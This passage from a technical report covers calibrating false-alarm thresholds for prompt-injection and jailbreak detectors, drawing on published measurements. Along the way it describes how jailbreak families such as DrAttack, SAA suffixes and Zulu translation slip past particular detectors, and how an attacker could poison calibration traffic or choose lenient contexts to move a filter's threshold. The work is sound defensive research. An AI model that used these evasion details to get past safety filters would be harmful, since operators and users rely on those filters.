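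The starting level is another source of error. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) notes that the formula holds only far out in the tail. Setting the level too high leaves too few scores for a stable fit, while setting it too low includes scores from outside the tail. The same paper credits Siffer and colleagues (2017) with extending the method to streaming data. According to *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019), Siffer and colleagues recommend starting at the 98th percentile and aiming for a tail probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

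*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2% of scores, but its target probability is a less ambitious 1%. It requires at least 30 scores in the tail, and therefore about 1,500 calibration scores. With that many scores, an operator could get a 1% threshold from the order-statistic rule without fitting a curve. Tail fitting is worth its extra assumptions only when the budget is too small for that rule to work with the available sample.

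These examples come from monitoring machines and traffic. Text detectors pose an additional problem because the highest-scoring benign texts can include a separate group of unusual ones, such as the harmless prompts with security vocabulary that received near-certain injection scores in *PIDS-Bench*. If the calibration set contains none of them, the fitted curve will underestimate how often benign texts score that high. The method also needs scores that vary smoothly near the top. 0DIN reports that SusFactor scores most prompts very close to 0 or 1, and that very low false-positive rates require thresholds near 0.99.

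### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal p-values with ordinary thresholds for language models that score emails, but did not test prompts. The dataset contained 39,935 public emails. The class to detect combined phishing and spam, and 71% of it was spam. The calibration set had 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones.

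They used three detectors. One was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on emails. The other two were the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted for a probability of phishing. They chose the ordinary thresholds to give an FPR of 1% on a separate validation set. They also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which maps scores to probabilities with a rising step function. The table gives results on the test set for a budget of 1%.

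| Detector | Threshold | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All the conformal thresholds stayed within the budget. The large differences for Claude and GPT-4o come from their coarse scores. BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, but Claude returned only 11 and GPT-4o 10. When hundreds of emails share one score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't separate tied emails either, so for Claude and GPT-4o they gave the same results as the ordinary threshold.

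Claude's ordinary threshold probably missed the budget by so much because it landed on a score that many emails shared, so the filter flagged all of them. Sampling error can't explain the miss. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, and at a true rate of 4%, about 68 of them would reach the threshold, while a 1% budget allows 17. Moving up to the next available score would have removed most of the excess, so the conformal threshold's advantage for Claude may come mostly from how it handles ties. A careful quantile rule could handle them just as well.

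GPT-4o had no usable threshold with an FPR between 0.1% and 1.5%, so it caught the same 56.4% of unwanted emails at every budget from 0.1% to 1%. Bista and colleagues would reject it as a detector at a 1% budget. They then ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers and averaged three runs per email, which gave 105 different scores. With the conformal threshold, it then caught 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%. A single random run, with 33 different scores, caught only 28.5%.

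Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's detection rate further, to 80.0%, with a measured FPR of 1.1%. But the outcome for 17.2% of the test emails then depended on the random number. In a prompt filter, this would let an attacker resend a blocked prompt until it got through, unless the operator fixed the random number for each text.

P-values also allow graded responses. Bista and colleagues suggest clearing an email when p is above 0.10, sending it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, sending it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocking it at 0.005 or below. The share of legitimate emails that reach a given level or a stricter one is at most that level's upper limit on p. Coarse scores weaken this scheme too. GPT-4o's decisions were the same at 0.005 and 0.01, so no email would have gone to the specialist.

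For BERT, the conformal threshold gave a small but useful gain. With unwanted mail at 2% of traffic, it reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 10 to 43) and had almost no effect on detection.

Bista and colleagues also varied the number of calibration emails for BERT. The average FPR was 0.6% at every size, but the standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000. They drew these smaller sets from the same 2,000 emails, so the results understate how much the FPR would vary across independent sets, especially at the larger sizes. Even the full set guarantees an FPR within 1% only on average. To be 95% confident of staying within 1%, an operator could allow only 12 of the 2,000 calibration emails above the threshold, instead of the 19 the p-value rule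 allows.

The rank argument applies to prompts as well as emails, but the detection rates may not hold even for other emails. A simple classifier identified an email's collection with 97.7% accuracy, so the detectors may have learned differences between collections. The guarantee also no longer holds when the legitimate texts change. BERT calibrated on one collection had an FPR of 2.1% on another.

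### Attacks hidden in the calibration set

An operator who samples live traffic will usually collect some attacks along with the benign texts. Suppose a calibration set of 10,000 inputs contains 60 unnoticed attacks, all of which score higher than every benign text. A threshold set for a 1% FPR leaves about 100 inputs above it, of which 60 are attacks and about 40 are benign. The true FPR is then about 40 in 9,940, or 0.4%.

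Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ benign texts and n₁ attacks in the calibration set, the FPR is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1))(1 − α − G),

where G is the expected share of the hidden attacks that score at or below the threshold. In the example, G is zero and the bound is 0.01 − (60/9,941)(0.99), or 0.40%.

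The operator stays within budget, but at a higher threshold than intended. For the bell-curve detector, reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.4% lowers the detection rate from 75% to about 64%. If the set contained 200 such attacks, the threshold would fall in the middle of the attacks' scores, and the filter would let through about half of similar later attacks.

Bashari and colleagues used six image data sets to measure the effect of outliers in the calibration data, with an FPR budget of 1%. When outliers made up 1%, 3% and 5% of that data, the FPR was 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively. With clean calibration data, the same detector would have caught 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 times as many outliers.

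Deleting the highest-scoring inputs as presumed attacks is an unsafe remedy, because some of them are benign. Removing those makes benign scores look lower than they are, so the threshold is set too low. In the same tests, this raised the FPR to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%, even though Bashari and colleagues deleted exactly as many inputs as there were outliers.

Operators can make the same mistake without noticing if they recalibrate only on texts that the filter has passed. If the old threshold flagged 1% of benign texts, the new one flags that 1% plus 1% of the rest, or about 2%. Another round raises the share to about 3%. Bista and colleagues warn more generally that automatically cleared emails are not a random sample of legitimate ones.

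A better remedy is to have a person review the top-scoring inputs and remove only those that are attacks. With 50 labels, this brought the FPR in the image tests back to 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.8% and recovered most of the lost detection. The supporting theory applies only when the number of labels is at most α(n + 1), which is 100 in the example with 10,000 inputs. Reviewing the top 100 inputs in that example would find all 60 attacks.

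Hidden attacks in the calibration data push the false-alarm rate below its target only if they tend to score higher than benign texts. An attacker who knows that the operator calibrates on live traffic can move the threshold in either direction. Planting high-scoring prompts raises it and makes later attacks easier. Flooding the service with low-scoring prompts lowers it. If 10,000 of them join 10,000 ordinary prompts, a nominal 1% false-alarm budget allows 200 inputs above the threshold, all of them ordinary, so the filter refuses 2% of legitimate requests.

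### A threshold above every benign prompt

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak filter with a default threshold of 0.25, chosen on validation data. At that threshold, the filter caught none of 60 prompts made with DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces and hides them in a harmless-looking template. They tried lower thresholds, and at 0.03 the filter caught all 60. The highest score among 2,000 benign test prompts was 0.027, so they report no false alarms at 0.03.

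Ahmed and colleagues used the attack scores to choose 0.03, but this doesn't invalidate the benign result. Any threshold above the highest benign score has an FPR no greater than that of a threshold set at that score. With 2,000 independent benign prompts, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 0.15% on prompts of the same kind. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 100% detection rate, because it was measured on the same 60 attack prompts used to choose the threshold.

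Going by these figures, benign data alone would have led to a better threshold than the default. The 99th percentile of the benign scores was 0.0087, so an operator willing to flag 1% of benign prompts would have set the threshold there. The filter would then have caught every DrAttack prompt without the operator needing to see one beforehand.

However, the paper's figures contradict each other. At a threshold of 0.25, it reports a precision of 95.2% and a detection rate of 95.9% on a test set of 2,568 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. This implies about 120 false alarms, or 6% of the benign prompts, which is impossible if none of them scored above 0.027. The paper also reports DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them all. If the 6% false alarm rate is correct, limiting false alarms to 1% would require a threshold above 0.25, and the filter would catch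 no DrAttack prompts. We can't tell from the published numbers which figures are correct.

The benign prompts are also a weakness, because all of them, in both training and testing, came from AlpacaEval, a curated set of instructions for comparing assistants, while the harmful prompts came from other collections. The classifier may have learned in part to recognise AlpacaEval, in which case ordinary users' prompts would score higher than the 2,000 benign test prompts.

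*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) sets its threshold without data from the unseen sources it later tests. Its method monitors a stream of jailbreaks to detect when they start coming from a new source, so a false alarm is one raised when every source is already known. It picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms under two caps, one for when a single known source is active and one for when the stream switches between known sources. The paper fixed both caps and the list of candidate thresholds before testing on any unseen source.

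### Meeting the budget without catching attacks

A filter that never intervenes has an FPR of zero, so it satisfies both the conformal and the order-statistic guarantee at any budget. Bashari and colleagues got such a filter when they calibrated on only the clean images from a random sample of 50. The smallest possible p-value was then about 2%, so with a budget of 1% the detector flagged nothing in any of the six data sets.

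Even with plenty of calibration data, a filter can meet its false-positive budget and still miss almost all attacks. In the tests by Bista and colleagues, tightening Claude's budget from 1% to 0.1% reduced its detection rate from 87.5% to 4.0%. The filter met both budgets, and an operator who had only the 2,000 legitimate emails could not have known how much the stricter one would reduce detection.

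## Whether a threshold holds in another environment

The guarantees for a false-alarm budget assume that future benign texts resemble the calibration texts. An operator can no longer rely on that assumption after moving a filter from a chatbot to an email agent, or when using a developer's preset threshold. Suppose a threshold gives an FPR of α on the benign texts of environment A. Its realised FPR in environment B is the share of B's benign texts that score at or above it. The threshold transfers if that share is close to α.

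To test whether a threshold transfers, a tester sets it in one environment and applies it unchanged in another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless standalone prompts, then applied it unchanged to emails, tables and other kinds of prompt. Biswas mainly wanted to study missed attacks, but the same procedure can also measure false alarms.

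### The total variation bound

In theory, the realised FPR has an upper limit. The total variation distance, ε, between two distributions of benign text is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. The texts that score at or above the threshold are one such set, so

FPR in B ≤ α + ε.

By the same argument, the FPR in B is at least α − ε. For a conformal threshold, the upper bound applies to the FPR averaged over draws of the calibration set.

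Suppose 3% of a chatbot's benign texts and 40% of a coding assistant's contain code, and the two services are otherwise alike. Then ε is 0.37, and a threshold with an FPR of 1% on the chatbot has an FPR of at most 38% on the coding assistant. If all the benign texts it flags on the chatbot contain code, it flags a third of the benign texts with code, so its actual FPR on the coding assistant is 13.3%.

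An operator can rarely use the bound because ε is unknown. Two samples of text hardly ever have a text in common, so counting matches doesn't give an estimate. It is easier to show that ε is large. If a classifier can tell A's texts from B's with accuracy a on an equal mix of the two, ε is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% puts ε at 0.8 or more, and the bound then allows an FPR above 80%. Comparing only the detector's scores in A and B would give a smaller distance, but this requires a sample of B's benign texts, which the operator could use to set a new threshold instead.

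### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* supplies the most detailed measurements of transfer for jailbreak detectors. The detector that stayed close to a 5% budget on held-out Dolly prompts is called MTK, and its FPR was far higher on prompts from real users. *Beyond AUROC* tested it alongside three other detectors that use the guarded model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.
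- The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the activations of the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.

A fifth detector, the baseline, uses only the text and measures its perplexity, or how improbable it is according to a language model. The guarded models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The real prompts came from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, with 500 benign prompts from each held back for testing. The table gives the realised FPR on ToxicChat for thresholds set to give a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts.

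| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations also exceeded 5%. The exception on both collections was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught only 3.7% of attacks at that threshold.

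With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a measured FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 figures in the table are higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Stray attacks among the real prompts don't explain it either, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference.

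The thresholds for MTK and the linear probe didn't transfer partly because 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts came from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore score unusually low, so a threshold based on them is also unusually low. GradSafe and the perplexity baseline have no such connection to Dolly, but their thresholds didn't transfer either.

GradSafe's threshold on Mistral had an FPR of 30.4% on ToxicChat. If its FPR on Dolly was 5%, then ε between the two datasets is at least 25 percentage points, or five times the FPR budget. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly.

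### What recalibration costs

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts fixed the false alarms. MTK's FPR on held-out ToxicChat prompts was then between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on the guarded model. Detection fell, however. For the linear probe, the average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreak changed as follows:

| Guarded model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
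|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Both columns use the same detector. With real users, the 95.4% on Llama 2 came with an FPR of 19.8%, so an operator limited to a 5% FPR could not have achieved it.

Detection rates also differ widely between attack families, which the averages hide. The table shows MTK's detection rates at the recalibrated 5% threshold for four of the twelve families. SAA puts a request into a template and adds a suffix found by automated search, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates over many rounds, and DrAttack splits a request into pieces.

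| Family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama 2 is 0.942. If benign and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 72% at an FPR of 5%. The measured rate is 11.4% because the SAA prompts have nearly identical scores, most of them just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increases detection from 11.4% to 100%.

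That difference in FPR is 11 of the 500 benign test prompts. With only 200 calibration texts, chance could determine whether the filter catches nearly all of this family or almost none. On Llama 3, by contrast, the low figure for SAA didn't depend on small changes in the threshold.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, so *Beyond AUROC* also tested 850 different requests. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.2% of these with the suffixes and 93.5% without them, although nobody had designed the suffixes to evade MTK.

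Excluding the perplexity baseline, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and guarded model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% threshold. With a 1% budget, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the best average detection rate, 41.6%. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%.

Adding examples of a missed family to the reference prompts can help the detector catch that family, but it also changes how well it detects others. Replacing 200 of MTK's malicious references with SAA-style prompts raised SAA detection on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. These figures use a new threshold, because changing the references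 also changes the scores of benign prompts.

The comparison doesn't establish a ranking of the detectors, because it used an adapted version of HiddenDetect and, on every model except Llama 2, an adapted version of GradSafe. The guarded models are also small and a few years old. Still, the false-alarm results are hard to dismiss, because they recur across detectors that score prompts in very different ways.

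### Benign text that resembles an attack

Some environments have more harmless text that looks like an attack. A programmer may ask whether to ignore a warning, and a security analyst may paste in an injection to ask how it works. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure how detectors handle prompts like the programmer's. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in injections than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three human reviewers filter the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the remaining words, 113 in each group.

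None of the four open-source injection detectors tested on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing trigger words, let through more than 60% of the prompts. Some newer safety classifiers do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. Because NotInject contains no attacks, this result doesn't show how well LLaDA-Guard detects them.

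A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) on a service depends on how much of the benign traffic resembles the prompts in NotInject, so its FPR on NotInject alone can't predict it. Suppose a detector flags 40% of such prompts and 0.5% of all other benign ones. If such prompts make up 0.5% of a general chatbot's benign traffic, the detector's FPR there is 0.7%. At a security company's help desk, where they might make up 20%, it is 8.4%.

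The help desk could raise its threshold, but that works only if attacks score higher than these prompts. *PIDS-Bench* tested this on 872 prompts about security, instructions and AI from public collections. It trained three kinds of detector and tried thresholds across the whole scale. Among thresholds that kept F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPR on the 872 prompts averaged 22.6% to 27.7%, depending on the detector. One trained detector gave 32.1% of the benign prompts in the wider stress set a score of 0.9 or higher. Training on more hand-written prompts of this kind nearly eliminated false alarms on similar hand-written test prompts, but left many on the public ones.

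A text's subject alone can cause false alarms. In the same benchmark, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, with its threshold set at 0.5, had an FPR of 0% on medical texts, 0.4% on code and 1.2% on financial texts. On legal texts, taken from European Court of Human Rights cases, its FPR was 25.2%.

Whether a threshold holds also depends on the format of the input. Liu ran detectors at their default thresholds on ordinary prose and on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

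| Detector | Prose | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

An operator who tested only on prose would reject Sentinel and might deploy Protect AI's classifier, which is the wrong choice for these agents judging by false alarms. Across all the detectors, those with more false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to have more on the other. An operator could use that pattern to shortlist detectors, but the first row of the table shows that it doesn't justify carrying over a threshold.

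Small changes in how text was presented had large effects on the FPR. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a field name, and removing those names cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7%. Sheltron, a detector that accepts a label for the source of a text, flagged 85.6% of benign τ-bench outputs when they were labelled "other" but 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results. A software update that reformats a tool's records could therefore change the FPR even if the users and their tasks stay the same. Removing the field names did not make PIGuard useful, however, as it still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at an FPR of 1%.

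### A new guarded model

If a detector reads the guarded model's activations, replacing that model changes the environment even if the traffic stays the same. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) studied this with SALLIE, a detector for text and images. At each of several layers, SALLIE finds the labelled reference examples whose activations are closest to those of the new input and calculates the share that are malicious. The score is the average of these shares. A different model produces different activations for the same examples and prompt, so the closest examples and the score can change.

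They chose shared settings using Gemma 3 and Phi 3.5, then moved the detector to Gemma 4. In one test they kept the shared thresholds. In another they reset only the thresholds, choosing the ones that missed the fewest attacks with an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data.

| Input to Gemma 4 | Shared threshold | F1 | Reset threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.589 | 0.79 |
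| Images | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.613 | 0.98 |

If the other settings stay fixed, the operator needs only benign validation inputs to reset the threshold, because the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets the cap. The operator also has to run all of the roughly 65,000 labelled reference examples through the new model, but without relabelling them. This approach failed with SmolVLM2, where no text threshold met the cap.

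The reset thresholds failed to transfer from the validation texts to the test texts. On the three models that had met the 0.1% cap, the FPR on test texts was 0.5% for Phi 3.5, 2.3% for Gemma 4 and 4.3% for Gemma 3. The validation set had 14,292 benign texts, more than enough to set a threshold for a 0.1% FPR, but 14,042 of them were multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The test texts came from reading-comprehension questions, Dolly and hotel reviews, so adding thousands more exam questions to the validation set would not have fixed the problem.

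Tuning more settings on the validation data can make transfer worse. When Azov and colleagues reset only the threshold, SALLIE with Phi 3.5 caught 97.5% of attacks on images, with no false alarms among 460 benign inputs. When they also chose the layers and other settings for that model, it caught every attack but wrongly flagged 10.7% of benign inputs.

### A budget met only on average

An operator with several environments might pool their benign texts and set one threshold for all of them. The guarantee then applies to the mixture. Suppose three environments share a filter with a budget of 1%:

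| Environment | Share of benign traffic | FPR | False alarms per 1,000,000 benign texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 0.5% | 4,500 |
| Medium | 9% | 4% | 3,600 |
| Small | 1% | 19% | 1,900 |
| All | 100% | 1% | 10,000 |

The filter meets its budget exactly, yet it blocks nearly one in five harmless texts in the small environment. An operator who monitors only the overall FPR would not see this. If the small environment's share of traffic grew to 10% and the large one's fell to 81%, the overall FPR would rise to about 2.7% without any change in the detector, the threshold or the texts within each environment.

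There are several ways to correct this, which differ in the data they need.

| Remedy | Data needed from the environment | Guarantee for that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold | At least 299 benign texts for a 1% budget at 95% confidence | Yes |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled texts similar to some of the existing calibration texts | Only if the weights are exact |
| Partial pooling | A few benign texts, plus data from many other environments | No |

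### Separate thresholds

Group-wise conformal calibration computes each text's p-value using only calibration texts from the same environment as that text. The rank argument for conformal p-values then applies within each environment, so the average FPR is at most α in each one, not just overall. The order-statistic rule also works separately for each environment.

Testing 50 environments with 299 texts each takes 14,950 texts. The operator can then be 95% confident about any one environment, but with 50 chances to be wrong, a few are likely to exceed the budget. To be 95% confident about all 50 together, the operator can allow each a 0.1% chance of failure, which takes 688 texts per environment, or 34,400 in total.

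Sampling in proportion to traffic wastes much of this effort. In the example with three environments, a random sample of 10,000 benign texts would contain about 9,000 from the large environment and only 100 from the small one. Sampling the same number from each would provide enough texts for all three.

Separate thresholds also shift missed attacks from some environments to others. Suppose the benign scores in each environment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred so that the shared threshold gives the false-positive rates above. Attack scores follow the same curve in all three environments, centred 3 points above the mean benign score in the large environment.

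| Environment | Detection at the shared threshold | Detection at its own 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 66% | 75% |
| Medium | 66% | 44% |
| Small | 66% | 15% |

With its own threshold, set to block 1% of harmless texts, the filter in the small environment no longer blocks one in five of them, but it catches only 15% of attacks. If that environment hosts a payment agent, its operator may prefer a false-positive budget well above 1%. Using the same budget everywhere is a judgement about how much harm missed attacks and blocked harmless texts do in each environment, which calibration doesn't measure.

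### Importance weighting

When an operator has few vetted benign texts from environment B but many from A, it is possible to reuse A's texts by giving more weight to those that are common in B. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) developed the conformal version in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The weight w(x) is the probability of text x in B divided by its probability in A. For calibration texts x₁ to xₙ, the weighted p-value is

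p(x) = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration texts with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)].

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With exact weights, the probability that a benign text from B has a p-value of α or less is at most α.

In the earlier example, 3% of the chatbot's texts and 40% of the coding assistant's contained code. A text with code therefore gets a weight of 0.40/0.03, or 13.3, and a text without code gets 0.60/0.97, or 0.62. Of 10,000 chatbot texts, 300 contain code, and the original 1% threshold flagged 100 of those. Those 100 texts make up 13.3% of the total weight, which matches the FPR on the coding assistant. Reducing this to 1% requires raising the threshold until only about seven of them are above it.

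The new threshold therefore depends on very few texts. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 1,750, so 10,000 chatbot texts give an estimate roughly as precise as 1,750 texts from the coding assistant would.

In practice, an operator doesn't know the exact weights but can estimate them by training a classifier on equal numbers of texts from A and B. If the classifier gives a text a probability q of coming from B, the text's estimated weight is q/(1 − q). The texts from B need no labels, but any attacks among them give extra weight to calibration texts that resemble attacks. If those calibration texts score high, the threshold rises and the filter misses more attacks.

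Weighting also can't make up for texts that are missing from A. A calibration set of prose contains nothing like τ-bench's customer records, so an operator could not have learned by reweighting it that Protect AI's classifier would flag two-thirds of those records. If the classifier used to estimate the weights separates A from B almost perfectly, few texts in A resemble those in B, and the operator needs benign texts from B. If the operator already has plenty of texts from B and knows that almost all are benign, setting the threshold on them directly is simpler and avoids the error in the weights.

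### Partial pooling for small environments

A new customer might supply only 50 benign texts. That is too few for a separate 1% threshold, but ignoring them would mean relying entirely on other customers' data. Partial pooling combines the two. If a candidate threshold flags k of the environment's n benign texts, and the average FPR across other environments at that threshold is μ, the estimate is

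(k + mμ) / (n + m).

The evidence from the other environments counts as much as m texts. The operator tries different thresholds and picks the lowest one whose estimate is within budget.

The value of m should depend on how much environments differ. If their false-positive rates have mean μ and variance v, a standard choice is m = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1. Suppose a threshold has an average false-positive rate of 1% in other environments and flags 4 of the new customer's 50 texts, or 8%.

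| Standard deviation of FPR across environments | m | Estimate for the new customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 395 | 1.8% |
| 2 percentage points | 24 | 5.7% |

If the other environments are much alike, the operator can attribute most of the 8% to chance. If they vary as much as in the second row, the other customers' data carry only as much weight as about 24 texts, and the operator should take the 8% seriously. The estimate can still be badly wrong for a customer unlike any of the others, such as the first law firm among hundreds of shops. The operator can start such a customer on a provisional threshold and replace it once there are 299 vetted benign texts. Until then, sending flagged texts to a human reviewer instead of blocking them would limit the harm from false alarms. It would also help build the calibration set, as long as the operator also samples texts that the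 filter passes.

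## Thresholds that change with context and over time

A threshold set separately for each environment still applies equally to every text there and stays fixed over time. Many filters let the threshold change between texts or over time. The term "adaptive threshold" covers three designs for doing this, which need different data and fail in different ways.

| Design | What moves the threshold | Example |
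|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Facts the application knows before it scores the text | A lower threshold for web pages than for typed questions |
| Feedback-driven | Labels on the filter's earlier decisions | A higher threshold after a run of false alarms |
| Session-dependent | Earlier events in the same conversation or task | A lower threshold after two suspicious messages |

An operator can list and test every value of a contextual threshold before launch, but can't do this for a feedback-driven threshold because its values depend on future traffic.

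### Context as an added term

Suppose a filter normally intervenes at a score of t₀, and at a lower score t_c in a risky context c. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)), which is zero at 0.5 and rises with the score. Let b be the log-odds of t₀ minus the log-odds of t_c. Then s ≥ t_c is the same condition as

log-odds(s) + b ≥ log-odds(t₀).

Lowering the threshold in a context is therefore the same as keeping a single threshold and adding a constant to the log-odds of every score in that context. This follows from algebra, so it holds whether or not the scores are calibrated.

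If they are calibrated, the cost rule and the prevalence correction supply the constant. For a detector trained on half attacks and half benign texts, the filter should intervene when

log-odds(s) + ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(C_FN/C_FP) ≥ 0,

where π is the prevalence of attacks in that context. The first added term depends on how common attacks are there, and the second on how much damage a missed one does. The table applies the formula to one text with a score of 0.60, using illustrative prevalences and costs.

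| Context | Prevalence | False alarm : miss | Added terms | Equivalent threshold | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's typed question, no tools | 1 in 10,000 | 1:100 | −4.6 | 0.990 | −4.2 | Pass |
| Web page, no tools | 1 in 1,000 | 1:100 | −2.3 | 0.909 | −1.9 | Pass |
| Web page, payment tool | 1 in 1,000 | 1:10,000 | +2.3 | 0.091 | +2.7 | Block |

With a score of 0.95, the filter would block the web page in both applications but still pass the employee's question.

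The added terms can't correct for a detector that scores harmless text differently in different contexts, as Protect AI's classifier did with prose and customer-service records, so the operator still has to measure how harmless text scores in each context.

Four sources, three levels of tool access and three classes of user make 36 combinations. Setting a separate threshold for each takes 299 benign texts per combination, or 10,764 in total. An operator who assumes that the effects of source, tool access and user class add up on the log-odds scale can instead estimate ten constants, one for each source, access level and user class. The FPR in any one combination is then no longer guaranteed.

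### Context an attacker can influence

The source of a text is fairly reliable context because the application itself fetched the text from there. An attacker can't make the application treat a web page as a typed prompt, but can choose where to plant the attack. If the filter is lenient with calendar invitations, the attacker will send one, or persuade a user to paste the text into the chat.

The application also controls which tools the agent can use. The threshold should reflect every tool the agent could use while the text is still in its context, not only the tool in use when the text arrives. For example, an agent may read a poisoned page while searching the web, then open the payment tool ten steps later while the page is still in its context.

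The user's standing, such as the age of the account or a verified identity, is easier to fake, since an attacker can steal an account or buy an old one. It is also irrelevant to most prompt injections, because an employee's good record is no evidence about who wrote the web page that the employee's assistant is summarising. Claims in the text itself, such as that it comes from the security team, are the least reliable context.

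Context that an attacker can fake should therefore only lower the threshold below its normal value, so that an attacker who fakes it gets the normal threshold at best.

### Context in a commercial filter

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* documents a filter that sits in front of web applications and lets customers write their own rules. The filter scores each prompt from 1 to 99 and, unlike on most scales, a lower score means an attack is more likely. Scores of 1 to 19 indicate a high likelihood of attack, 20 to 49 a moderate one and 50 to 99 a low one. The suggested cut-offs for customers' rules are below 50 (strict), below 30 (moderate) and below 20 (conservative).

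Some of the sample rules use thresholds that depend on context. One blocks prompts that score below 30 if Cloudflare's separate bot score suggests the traffic is automated. Another blocks prompts that score below 40 if they contain personal data, and a third applies a cut-off of 20 to a single address within the application. Customers can also respond to a score below 40 with a challenge, which is an extra check on the visitor, instead of a block.

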